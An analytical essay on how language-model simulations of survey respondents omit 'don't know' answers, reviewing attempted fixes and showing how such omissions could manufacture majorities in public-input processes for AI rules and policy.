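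The role of training text is the hardest to isolate, because nobody can change the text an existing model was trained on. Researchers could instead train two small models from scratch on the same material, adding to one model's text many interviews in which people said they had no opinion. If that model gave realistic "don't know" answers on subjects the interviews had not covered, and the other did not, the lack of such interviews in training text would be a likely cause. The causes may also strengthen one another, as party exaggeration and the rule of choosing the most likely answer do, so the researchers should test the changes together as well as separately.

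## Can prompting, training or statistical correction restore the missing "don't know" answers?

These methods might restore the missing "don't know" answers, but none of the studies discussed here has shown that they do. Researchers have tried giving models richer personas, telling them how often to expect "don't know", asking them to estimate a whole group's answers directly, and training them further on survey data. Most of these studies gave the model no "don't know" option or did not report how often the model used one. A small survey of real people can correct the overall rate of "don't know" answers, but if the model never gives that answer, the correction comes entirely from the people surveyed.

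### More information about each person

In September 2025, Verasight tested whether a simulation improves when the model is given more information about each person and reasons before answering. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, started with the set-up that performed best in the firm's first study. They told the model to think through each trait step by step, added official records of whether the person had voted in 2024, switched to the newer GPT-5, and finally added the person's view of Donald Trump's tariffs.

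A different set-up did best on each of the three questions. For Trump's approval rating, every enriched version was less accurate than the original, and the one with the most information was the worst. That same version came within a point of the real result on which party people would vote for in Congress, but it was off by 11.3 points on immigration.

Missing "don't know" answers can't directly explain the immigration error, because that question made both people and the model choose between legal status and deportation. The other two questions offered "don't know/not sure", but Morris and colleagues give no rates for it. They report that the extra political information improved the model's match with individual people but not with the totals, and suggest that the model probably misallocated undecided respondents.

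A simulation can match more individuals but get the overall balance of opinion wrong. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people support a policy, 400 oppose it and 200 don't know. One simulation gets 280 people on each side right, puts the other 120 from each on the wrong side, and splits the unsure evenly. It matches 560 people and correctly shows equal support and opposition. A second simulation gets 340 on each side right but assigns all 200 unsure people to "oppose". It matches 680 people but shows 60% opposition. Huang and Lee found a similar trade-off in their vaccine study, where changing the prompt could improve agreement with individuals but worsen the fit to the whole distribution.

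### Telling the model how many people don't know

Verasight's next system, THESEUS, addressed "don't know" answers directly. Morris and colleagues published it in June 2026 as the strongest version of the approach they could build. It works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from the anonymised records of the American Community Survey, a large census survey.
2. Add facts about the area where each person lives, such as its median income and its 2020 vote.
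3. Estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, financial situation and main source of news, using statistical models fitted to about 15,000 people whom Verasight had polled.
4. Give this profile to GPT-5.4 and ask for the probability of every answer to 16 questions.
5. Weight the results to match the census and the political make-up of the polls.

All 16 questions offered "don't know" or "not sure". The fourth step keeps a probability for every answer, so "don't know" can remain in the results even if it is never a persona's most likely answer.

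The prompt also gave GPT-5.4 expected "don't know" rates of 2–5% for presidential approval and voting, 8–15% for subjects such as the economy, and 18–35% for obscure policies. According to the prompt, younger people, less educated people and those who pay little attention to the news are much more likely to say "don't know", and this should often be their most probable answer on obscure policies.

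Across the 16 questions, the simulated share of an answer was off by an average of 6.6 points. Morris and colleagues report an error for each question but no separate error for "don't know". Their figures do limit how large it could have been. The real and simulated shares each add up to 100%, so the overestimates on a question must equal the underestimates, and no single option can account for more than half of the total error:

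largest possible error on one option = number of options × average error ÷ 2

| Question | "Don't know" rate in the prompt | Average error (points) | Largest possible error on "don't know" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 2–5% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Trump's job performance | 2–5% | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 18–35% | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| Federal budget | 18–35% | 11.0 | 22.0 |
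| Considering a third-party candidate | 18–35% | 10.1 | 25.3 |

The maximum error of about 13 points on DC statehood is the error on one of the three options, "support", "oppose" or "not sure", but the published figures don't show which. The advice in the prompt failed if it was "not sure", but otherwise the simulation may have had the right share of unsure people and still got the split between support and oppose wrong.

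The low limits for the first two questions don't show that the advice worked. Even a simulation with no unsure people would be off by only about 3 points on the Trump question.

Step-by-step reasoning cut the average error of THESEUS from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, although it had made no consistent difference in September. The reasoning steps included the advice about who tends to say "don't know", and that advice may have produced some of the gain. Morris and colleagues don't report a version with the reasoning but not the advice.

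### Is a rate in the prompt a prediction?

If the prompt gives 18–35% as the share of people who will be unsure about DC statehood and the simulation produces 25%, the model has mostly repeated what it was told. The prompt also lists statehood, the budget and third parties as obscure topics, and all three were among the test questions. Morris and colleagues correctly stress that the model never sees the answers used to judge it, but a range is still information about the answer, and they don't explain where the ranges came from.

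A forecaster who knows that about a quarter of people have no opinion on obscure policies should use that fact. But credit for the resulting accuracy belongs to whoever sorted the questions into categories. The language model still has to do better than a rule that needs no language model, such as giving every question the midpoint of its range.

For obscure policies, the midpoint of the range in the prompt is 26.5%. Suppose the true "don't know" rates on three such questions are 20%, 26% and 34%. Guessing the midpoint each time would be off by an average of 4.8 points. A model that returned 22%, 27% and 32% would be off by an average of 1.7 points, so it would have added information beyond the range. A model that returned 30%, 25% and 22% would be off by an average of 7.7 points, even though all three figures are within the range.

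A researcher could also switch the numbers, telling the model to expect 2–5% on statehood and 18–35% on Trump. If the simulated rates followed the prompt both times, the researcher would have supplied them. Another test is whether simulated women are more likely to choose "don't know", since women were among the groups that did so in the Pew experiment. The prompt doesn't mention gender, so that pattern would have come from the model. More unsure answers among the young and the less educated would prove little, because the prompt mentions age and education.

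Every persona may also copy the average. When Morris and colleagues added a briefing on current news to the prompt, the model used its picture of national opinion to decide how each person should answer, and differences between people shrank. If the same happened with "don't know", someone who reads the news daily and someone who avoids it might both get a 26% chance of being unsure. The total would be right, but the simulation would not show who lacked an opinion.

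The instructions are also inconsistent about deportation. They list it among the topics that many Americans have never considered, which implies a rate of 18–35%, but they give a rate of 8–15% for "immigration direction". The deportation question had one of the largest errors, 9.2 points, though nothing published links that error to the inconsistency.

### Asking for a whole group's answers at once

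THESEUS collects probabilities for one person at a time. Researchers can instead ask a model once how a whole group would answer. Gong and colleagues compared this method with repeated persona answers on the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. GPT-4o-mini's direct estimate was closer to the human distribution in 77.3% of 1,680 question-group combinations, and it took one request instead of twenty.

Repeated persona answers were sometimes more accurate than the direct estimate when a group was nearly unanimous. In those cases the model gave the same answer all twenty times, which was almost right, while the direct estimate spread people too widely across the possible answers.

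Errors in direct estimates were also more predictable than errors in repeated persona answers. A statistical model that knew only the question's topic and the group could explain about half of the variation in the direct estimates' errors on questions it hadn't seen, but none of the variation in the persona answers' errors. A pollster could therefore use the language model's direct estimates where their errors are likely to be small and interview people about everything else.

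The comparison did not test "don't know" because the prompt specified exactly one number for each position on the scale, though adding one for "don't know" would be simple. GPT-4o-mini may also have been trained on summaries of the survey's results, which came out several months before its training data ended.

The distributions that models state can be too even, which can make them look accurate when people's answers also happen to be evenly spread. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) studied how three open models estimate the answers of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. The entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they were spread, averaged 0.77 for people, between 0.17 and 0.51 for the models' token probabilities, and between 0.83 and 0.87 for the distributions they stated. The stated distributions were much closer to the human ones, but slightly too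 even. One model seemed to represent Mongolia better than almost any other country, largely because Mongolian answers happened to be spread nearly evenly.

A distribution that is too even includes some "don't know" answers even if the model has learned nothing about indecision. Suppose a model's estimate is 80% the true distribution and 20% an even split among three options. The "don't know" rate would rise only from 29% to 30% on Morris's zoning question, but from 3% to 9% on the Trump question. A researcher who tested only the zoning question would conclude that the model had reproduced the missing "don't know" answers.

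Liu and colleagues also found that, on 37% of questions, the most common answer in a stated distribution differed from the one the model itself would give. They propose blending the stated distribution with the distribution of the model's own answers. In a wider test with six models, this raised agreement with the model's own answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the distance from the human results grew from 28.8 to 33.8 points. A pollster who wants only the totals has no reason to accept that loss of accuracy. It might be worthwhile for a researcher who also wants simulated individuals to answer follow-up questions, because those replies come from the model's own answers.

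### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, can bring a model's answers closer to those of real populations. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports that small open models improved even on a survey that was not part of their training. Whether they would learn to say "don't know" depends on whether the training data kept those answers. If those answers were removed and the remaining percentages rescaled to total 100, a model would learn that everybody has a view, and more such training would make the problem worse.

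*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* used 53 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel. It excluded questions that had more than ten options, had redacted answers, or depended on an earlier question. These rules don't address nonresponse, so refusals to the remaining questions could have been either kept or deleted. Anyone who publishes a training set like this should state whether it includes refusals.

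Training on individual answers is a natural way to teach indecision, because a real person's "don't know" can be the correct answer to a training example. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) trains the open model Qwen3-14B in this format, with one respondent and one question in each example. It then draws the model's answers at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely answers more likely and rare ones rarer. If the model gives option *i* a probability pᵢ, its share at temperature *T* is

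pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ (p₁^(1/T) + … + pₖ^(1/T))

for *k* options. (This assumes that the first token already distinguishes the options.) With perfectly accurate probabilities for the zoning question, the share of "don't know" answers at 0.6 would fall only from 29% to 26%. On Trump, it would fall from 3% to about 0.5%. A model could therefore learn the right rates and still report too few unsure people. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this.

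Morris and colleagues point out a further limit of fine-tuning. Training a model on opinions about a new event requires first surveying people about that event, which makes the simulation unnecessary. But predicting "don't know" rates may not require data on each new event, because a model trained on thousands of questions with their "don't know" rates might learn what makes a subject obscure to most people. Researchers could test this by leaving entire topics out of the training data and checking the model's "don't know" rates on those topics.

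### First whether, then what

Morris and colleagues suggest that future systems might have a separate stage for forming opinions, which would predict who has none. The simplest version splits each answer into two steps:

chance of an answer = chance of having an opinion × chance of that answer among people with an opinion

The chance of "don't know" is then one minus the chance of having an opinion. The table applies this to 1,000 invented people with different levels of interest in politics. I chose the percentages so that the totals match the zoning poll.

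| Interest in politics | People | Chance of an opinion | Limit the rules, if they have one | Limit | Keep | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 250 | 92% | 50% | 115 | 115 | 20 |
| Medium | 350 | 80% | 40% | 112 | 168 | 70 |
| Low | 400 | 50% | 27% | 54 | 146 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 71% | 40% | 281 | 429 | 290 |

The same people should be much less unsure about Trump. One way to represent this is to give each question a familiarity score and multiply everyone's odds of having an opinion by it. On zoning, the least interested group has odds of 1 to 1. If Trump's score is 16 times as high, their odds become 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of having an opinion. The chance rises to about 98% in the middle group and 99% in the most interested one. Overall, 3% of the public would then say "don't know", as in the real poll.

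This agreement isn't evidence for the model, since 16 was chosen to produce it. The difficult part is estimating a question's familiarity before anyone has answered it. A researcher could fit the estimate to old polls that offered "don't know", using features such as how often newspapers had covered the subject, then test it on new questions.

The two steps can also use different tools. THESEUS already has statistical models that estimate party and ideology from 15,000 real interviews, and a similar model could estimate each person's chance of saying "don't know". The language model would then only have to supply the opinions of people who have them. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) similarly uses one fine-tuned component to estimate how often each answer occurs and another to estimate which answers occur together in the same person. Separating the two improved the combinations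 of answers without making answers to individual questions less accurate. The results still fell short of a fresh sample of real people, and the paper did not test "don't know" answers.

Whichever tool supplies the first step, the simulation has to draw from the probabilities. If it always took the more likely outcome, nobody in the high and medium groups would be unsure. It also has to keep part of each persona's tendency to answer "don't know" fixed across questions, so that some personas give that answer repeatedly, as some real people do.

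The model simplifies "don't know" answers by treating people who have never heard of a policy the same as people who are torn over it. It doesn't fit people who hide an opinion, because their chance of answering depends on what their answer would be. A third step could cover them, but it would need evidence about opinions that people don't report.

### Personas with little interest, and supervisors that judge knowledge

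Some recent personas do vary in their interest in politics. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang and colleagues assign high engagement to 25% of personas, medium to 35% and low to 40%. Low-engagement personas are described as rarely following politics and forming opinions issue by issue. They are also more likely to depart from their party's usual position.

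With Qwen3.8-27B, these new personas switched sides on an issue between two interviews 7.4% of the time, compared with 8.1% for real people. Ordinary personas switched about twice as often as real people. When Bang's team compared methods at a similar level of consistency, the new personas also came closest to matching how real people's opinions on different issues are related.

But the design makes uninterested people's opinions unusual without reducing how many they have. One example persona rarely follows politics, yet its description says that its views on regulating banks are noticeably more liberal than those of people with similar politics, and gives its positions on four other issues. It has to answer each question with a number on a scale. The study therefore didn't test "don't know" rates, and without changes its personas would probably be poor at reproducing them.

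Bang and colleagues chose this design partly because, in one of their surveys, people with weaker party ties gave answers at least as stable as those of strong partisans. This is weak evidence that uninterested people hold stable opinions. None of the three surveys measured interest in politics, so the researchers used party ties as a proxy, and this one used a convenience sample recruited online.

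A second model could also judge what a person would know. Kang and colleagues pair a base model, which proposes several replies, with an instruction-tuned supervisor that can select one but not rewrite it. They describe a possible extension in which the supervisor estimates the probability that someone with a given background would know a fact. It would then use that probability to decide at random whether to accept a reply that uses the fact or have the base model try again without it.

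Kang's team studied dialogue, not surveys, and did not test this extension or measure "don't know" rates. But one result shows why a base model might be the better starting point. In a travel-planning task, each user had a private list of preferences to bring up. Human users averaged 0.9 preferences per message and the base models between 0.9 and 1.2, while the tuned models averaged between 2.8 and 6.6. When the assistant opened by asking how the user was, one tuned model's reply included wishes for outdoor seating and COVID-friendly places.

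Asking the model to try again without using a fact may not work, because Lee's team found that facts about real products affected the ratings of personas described as never having heard of those products. Having the program itself record "don't know" whenever the supervisor rejects a reply would be safer, but it would produce too many "don't know" answers, since people also answer questions about things they know nothing about.

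A supervisor has to take account of how a question is asked as well as what the person knows. Suppose half the public has heard of a policy, and 95% of those people give an opinion. When interviewers simply asked for an opinion on the fictitious Public Affairs Act, about a third of people gave one. If the uninformed half did the same for this policy, 36% of the public would say "don't know". If interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, and a tenth of the uninformed half still gave one, the figure would be about 48%. A supervisor that turned all ignorance into "don't know" would produce 53% in both cases.

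### Correcting the rate with real answers

A researcher who can afford a small survey can use it to correct a large simulation. One method is prediction-powered inference, which measures the simulation's error among people who really answered and subtracts it from the simulated total:

corrected rate = simulated rate + (real rate − simulated rate among the people surveyed)

Suppose a simulation never answers "don't know" about zoning, while 29% of 200 real people do. The corrected rate is 0 + (29 − 0) = 29%, with a margin of error of about six points either way, the same as for a poll of 200 people with no simulation. The correction fixes the average, but only by using the real people's answers. If the simulation could partly predict which people were unsure, running it would reduce the margin of error.

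The correction depends on the small survey being representative. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) discusses the method without testing it, and adds that the correction remains biased when people's reasons for not answering are related to what they would have answered.

Adjusting simulated results to match published totals is even simpler. But this method takes the "don't know" rate as an input, as the THESEUS prompt does, so it works only for questions that a pollster has already asked.

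### Filling in missing answers is the opposite task

Survey researchers have long used statistical methods, called imputation, to replace missing answers with plausible ones. Imputation fills gaps in the data, whereas a faithful simulation has to reproduce them. Good results at imputation are therefore no evidence that a model can predict when people will say "don't know" or give no answer.

How hard it is to impute missing answers depends on why they are missing. Some may be missing by chance, for instance because a page failed to load. Whether an answer is missing can also depend on something the researcher knows about the respondent, as when conservatives skip a question more often than liberals. Statistical methods can allow for that. The hardest case is when people skip a question because of the answer they would have given.

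Holtdirk and colleagues tested six open language models in all three situations. Their main comparison used 140 opinion questions from Pew's panel. For each question, they sampled 500 people who had answered it, deleted half of the answers and had each method fill them in. They checked whether the completed data still showed the true relationship between that opinion and political ideology.

The best language-model method gave the model the answers of 100 similar respondents. Its typical error was about the same as a standard statistical method's, but each run took about 15 minutes on specialised hardware, while the statistical methods took seconds. Personas without such examples did worse, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 60% to 78% of the time.

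This is a fair test of imputation, but every deleted answer was one a respondent had actually given. A real "don't know" may have no opinion behind it, and the study can't show what a model should put in its place.

Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, report a slightly better result for a language model. They used a survey of 946 Florida residents about their preparations for Hurricane Milton and simulated whole blocks of answers going missing for reasons related to the answers themselves. Their best method had about 4% less error than the best statistical method. Its average bias was close to zero because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and its estimates were too low for people with several disadvantages, such as a low income and a disability. The survey asked questions such as when people began to prepare. Someone who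 skips that question still has a true answer to recover, even if it is that they never began.

People who say "don't know" to an opinion question may lean differently from those who answer. Suppose 500 people favour a school integration plan and 500 oppose it, and that 5% of supporters and 25% of opponents say "don't know" to avoid seeming prejudiced. The survey will record 475 in favour, 375 against and 150 unsure. A method that learns only from the recorded answers will assign about 84 of the 150 to the supporters, when only 25 belong there. Support will appear to be 56% instead of 50%.

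A language model might do better because it has information from outside the survey. When missing answers depended on the opinions themselves, Holtdirk's team found that prompting with personas but no example answers came closest to the true distribution of the missing answers, because the model hadn't learned from the distorted set of observed answers. The confidence intervals from this method were still unreliable. The team suggests using statistical methods for the main estimate and language models to explore how much the results would change under different assumptions about the people who didn't answer.

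No method can determine from the table alone whether the 150 "don't know" answers hide opinions. The table would look the same if 475 people favoured the plan, 375 opposed it and 150 had never thought about it. A simulation of the survey has to return those numbers in either case. Imputation would recover 150 opinions if people had hidden them, but would invent 150 if people had none.

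## What goes wrong if a simulated public sets an AI system's values or a government's policy?

A simulated public without undecided people can produce a majority that doesn't exist. If a zoning reform needed the support of most respondents, it would fail in Morris's real sample, where 28% were in favour, and pass in the simulated one, where 59% were. There seems to be no public record of an AI developer letting simulated people choose its model's rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked real people when they consulted the public about how their models should behave. But companies already sell simulated publics for other decisions, and the rules for counting unsure people were written for real participants.

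### How a public vote became rules for a chatbot

Public opinion becomes an alignment target when developers train an AI system to follow it. The most direct way to do this is to have people vote on the system's rules. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input to AI, tried this in 2023, as *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. On the online platform Polis, participants added short statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

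The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution" of 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists them, and a typical one is "Choose the response that is most respectful." They then trained a model to prefer responses that fit these principles.

For each statement, participants could choose "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure". The last option combines people who can't decide with people who simply want to move on. To select statements, the team used a score that rewards agreement across groups. Polis sorts participants into groups with similar voting records (there were two in this case), and the score is

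score = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2 × …

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the score is meant to let even a small group block a statement it unanimously opposes. The share agreeing is the number of "agree" votes divided by all votes on the statement, with a small adjustment that matters only when there are few votes. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score exactly as much as a disagreement does. People who never saw the statement aren't counted.

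Huang and colleagues' selection resulted in a minimum score of 0.723. If two groups agree with a statement equally often, it needs about 85% agreement in each to reach that score.

| Agree / disagree / pass | Pass counts as a full vote (Polis) | Pass counts as half a vote | Passes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 / 14 / 0 | 0.74, adopted | 0.74, adopted | 0.74, adopted |
| 80 / 0 / 20 | 0.64, rejected | 0.79, adopted | 1.00, adopted |

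Under the Polis rule, the statement that nobody opposes fails, while the one that 14% oppose succeeds. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, one contributor objected and suggested that a pass might count half as much as a disagreement. Someone replied that having two versions of the score would confuse people, but saw the case for a separate measure that penalises disagreement.

The existing rule is reasonable because a principle that shapes a widely used chatbot should perhaps have active support, not just an absence of objections. But the rule works as intended only if unsure people appear in the data. If simulated participants who never passed had voted on the second statement, the 20% of votes that were passes would have gone to agree or disagree. Even if half of them had gone to disagree, the score would have been 0.81 and the statement would have become a principle.

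Passes were probably not very common in the real process. Huang and colleagues measured how divisive each statement was with

polarisation = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|

which is 1 when the two sides are equal. It would also be 1 if everybody passed, although a statement on which nobody takes a side is hardly divisive. They therefore calculated a second version, multiplied by the share of votes that were not passes, on the grounds that passes indicate "neutrality or indecision". The median fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. That suggests that roughly a tenth of the votes on a typical statement were passes, though medians give only a rough idea.

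The rate may be low partly because the team screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without the screening produced poor data. The team cited a finding that 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023, and assumed that the screening would not bias the sample much. But that leaves about four in ten Americans who had not heard of ChatGPT, and they might well have been unsure what rules it should follow.

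Polis also collects less evidence about statements that leave people unsure. *Polis*, by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, gives the formula for choosing which statements to show next, which includes the factor (1 − share passing)². If half the voters pass on one statement and a tenth pass on another, the first is about a third as likely to be shown, other things being equal. This saves participants' time, but fewer people get the chance to say they are unsure about the first statement.

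### Rankings that leave no room for "unsure"

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples instead of rules. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

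The account mentions no way to rank two responses as equal or to answer "unsure". A ranking of four responses orders six pairs, and a participant with no preference within a pair still has to rank one response above the other. Participants could mention their doubts in the written explanation, but the ranking would not show them.

OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Suppose OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, and a fifth of the comparisons came from people who had no preference and chose at random. Half of those choices would disagree with the model by chance, which would account for 10 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement. Random choices would probably not have produced many new rules, though, because OpenAI looked for preferences shared across the crowd. They would mostly have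 made it harder to see how many people cared.

OpenAI developed proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted the changes, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' written explanations supported each change, opposed it or did not comment on it. The "did not comment" category is important because a model that tends to supply opinions might count an explanation about something else as support, which would make the proposal seem more popular than it was.

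OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, which it lists among the study's limitations. After internal review it adopted some changes, deferred others and rejected the rest, so the public's rankings were only advisory. The company has continued to say it is investing in collective alignment, most recently in *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

### Simulated participants

Developers could also train a model to reproduce the spread of a population's answers. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues call this "distributional" pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). If the target were the zoning poll, the model would favour limiting the rules in 28% of its replies, favour keeping them in 43%, and say it didn't know in the other 29%. If the developers dropped the "don't know" answers before training, the model would always take a side.

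What people believe about an issue is a separate question from how they want an AI system to discuss it. Someone who says she doesn't know whether to change the zoning rules isn't asking a chatbot to be ignorant about zoning. *Collective Constitutional AI* found that a model trained on the public's principles matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, by two to three percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often, as several of the public's principles on impartiality would suggest. Following people's rules more closely can therefore make a model's survey answers less like theirs.

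In other proposals, simulated representatives vote. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built an early version in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018). It used the choices of 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine website, which asks whom a driverless car should save when it can't save everyone. The system estimated how each person would judge new cases, then combined the estimates to make a decision. Because the website asked people to choose between two outcomes, the system could predict which one a person would pick, but not whether that person had a view. It was a demonstration and did not control real cars.

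The "Habermas Machine" from Google DeepMind keeps real people more closely involved. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Thousands of people in Britain have used it in experiments. Participants write down their opinions, a language model drafts statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. A simulated election based on the predicted rankings picks the winner. The participants then judge the winning statement and can criticise it. If the second model gave someone a preference she didn't have, she would have a chance to object, which she wouldn't have if the public were purely simulated.

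Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, tested a more practical use, helping fact-checkers decide which false claims to examine first. They asked nine models to answer as a man, a woman or an average person and rate how harmful various claims were to particular groups. The average person's rating should fall between the men's and the women's. If men rate a claim 2 out of 6 and women 4, no mixture of the two can average 5.

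One study tested four wordings of a prompt asking models for the average opinion on four divisive topics, and counted a model as consistent if its average fell in the right range for at least 80% of the claims. Only 12 of the 96 combinations of model, topic and wording passed, and no model passed the full set of checks. Training on a small set of human answers, or including such answers in the prompt, made the differences between men and women more realistic but did little to improve consistency. The study used rating scales and did not test "don't know" answers, but it is still relevant because a simulated vote is hard to interpret if no possible population could have cast it.

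### How 28% becomes a majority

The effect of missing indecision on a decision depends on how the decision-maker treats people who don't know. Three simple rules are:

- **Abstention.** Adopt the proposal if it has a majority among people with an opinion.
- **A vote for no change.** Adopt it only if it has a majority of all respondents, which has the same effect as counting every "don't know" as a "no".
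- **A reason to wait.** If more than 20% of people don't know, consult further or leave the choice to users. Otherwise, go with the majority.

The table applies them to the zoning poll and to an invented proposal. For the invented proposal, the simulation gets the balance of opinion right but has no undecided people.

| For / against / don't know | Abstention | Vote for no change | Reason to wait |
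|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning, real people: 28/43/29 | Fails (39%) | Fails (28%) | Consult |
| Zoning, simulated people: 59/41/0 | Passes (59%) | Passes (59%) | Passes |
| Invented, real people: 40/31/29 | Passes (56%) | Fails (40%) | Consult |
| Invented, simulated people: 56/44/0 | Passes (56%) | Passes (56%) | Passes |

The zoning reform passes in the simulation under every rule, mostly because the simulation also misidentified the larger side. The invented case separates this error from the missing "don't know" answers. Under the abstention rule, the simulation leads to the right decision even though it has no undecided people. Under the other rules, those missing answers alone change the decision.

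It is easy to work out when this will happen. Let *d* be the share of people who don't know and *s* the share who support the proposal. A simulation that has the right balance but no undecided people will report support of *s* ÷ (1 − *d*). It will therefore wrongly pass a proposal that needs a majority of everyone whenever

(1 − d) ÷ 2 < s ≤ 50%

If a simulation leaves out undecided people, it can show majority support for a proposal that less than half the public supports. When 29% are undecided, this happens to any proposal with between 35.5% and 50% support. When 3% are undecided, as on Trump's approval, the range is only 48.5% to 50%. The danger is greatest on obscure subjects, and many detailed rules for AI systems are obscure to most people.

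A larger simulated sample would make the mistake look more certain. With 5,000 simulated people, the usual formula would give the 59% support a margin of error of about 1.4 points, though real support was 31 points lower. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of simulated people in THESEUS from 500 to 5,000, its average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

Rules that require agreement across groups rely on estimates of opinion within each group, which simulations tend to get most wrong. THESEUS was off by 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, against 6.6 for the public as a whole, because it pulled both parties towards an even split. If 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans agree with a statement, its Polis-style score is 0.18. A simulation that reported 76% and 32% would raise the score to 0.24 and make the statement seem to have more common support than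 it does. Other models exaggerate party differences, which would have the opposite effect.

### Which rule is fairest?

Counting "don't know" as abstention is familiar from elections, and it stops people with no interest in a subject from blocking those who care about it. But it can also let a small minority decide the outcome. If 70% of people don't know, 16% can outvote 14%. Requiring a minimum number of people with opinions would prevent this, but a simulation in which everybody has an opinion would always meet the minimum. Counting "don't know" as abstention also assumes that the undecided can safely be left out, and Berinsky's work on exclusion bias gives reasons to doubt this on some subjects.

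Treating "don't know" as a vote for no change protects people from reforms they haven't considered. Governments usually have an existing law to keep, but for a new AI system, "no change" may just mean whatever the developer chose before asking anyone. The result also depends more on how the proposal is worded. Suppose 40% want a chatbot to give political opinions when asked, 31% don't want it to, and 29% don't know. Neither "The AI should give political opinions" nor "The AI should not give political opinions" gets a majority, so the developer has no rule from the public and has to decide alone.

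Leaving the choice to users avoids forcing one answer on everybody. OpenAI already lets users personalise its models and suggests that there could eventually be several default behaviours that reflect different values. But most settings need a default, and people who don't know what they want are probably the least likely to change it. Some choices also affect other people, so they can't be left to individual users. A user shouldn't be able to switch off a rule against helping with scams, and a city can't have a different zoning law for each resident.

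Consulting the public further seems the best response when many people are undecided and a delay would do little harm, though it takes time and money. Leaving out indecision is particularly harmful under this rule, because a decision-maker relying on a simulation with no undecided people would never see the evidence that they should go back to real people.

### Who uses simulated publics?

Research firms are selling and testing simulated respondents, with different limits on their use. Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* describes a partnership between Gallup, the polling company, and Simile, an AI company founded by Stanford researchers. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave in-depth interviews. Simile's method turns each person's interview and survey answers into an "agent" that predicts how people might answer new questions.

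Gallup will not use the agents for its published estimates of public opinion or to replace real people in its long-running surveys. It thinks they could help test questionnaires, explore ideas before a full study and model hard-to-reach groups. Early results were close enough to human answers for Gallup to continue, particularly on subjects the interviews had covered. It plans to check how accuracy varies with subject, demographic group, response scale and time. Gallup does not list "don't know" rates among these checks, though tests of different question formats could naturally include them.

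Some vendors go further and sell "samples" made up entirely of synthetic responses, according to Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*. New Statesman (2026) calls synthetic respondents perhaps the most controversial use of AI in modern polling. The research company Verian explains synthetic samples on its website but says it is committed to keeping real voices central to its work, especially where research informs public policy.

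There is little evidence that governments use simulated publics. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that governments are increasingly turning to AI to predict how communities will respond to policies, such as zoning reforms, but it names no agency or decision that relied on such a prediction. Governments have, however, consulted real people online for years. In 2015, a consultation in Taiwan on whether and how to regulate Uber drew close to 2,000 people to Polis, according to Small and colleagues. Their analysis included only the 1,238 people who had cast at least seven votes.

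The Collective Intelligence Project is developing a way to test simulated publics before anyone relies on them. As eWEEK describes it, a model receives a real group's demographics and earlier survey answers, then predicts how the group's answers to a new question will be distributed. Researchers compare the prediction with the group's actual answers. This could show whether the model leaves out people's indecision, if the surveys offered "don't know" as an option and the scoring included those responses.

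It seems fairly safe for a government to use a simulation only to prepare for a real consultation. The risk increases if officials use the simulated result to decide whether to hold a consultation, or if they publish the simulated result as the public's view. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that AI can blur the line between measuring opinion and manufacturing it. A headline reporting that 59% want zoning reform might persuade some of the 29% who had no view, and a later poll of real people could then seem to confirm the simulation.

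### What the professional rules require

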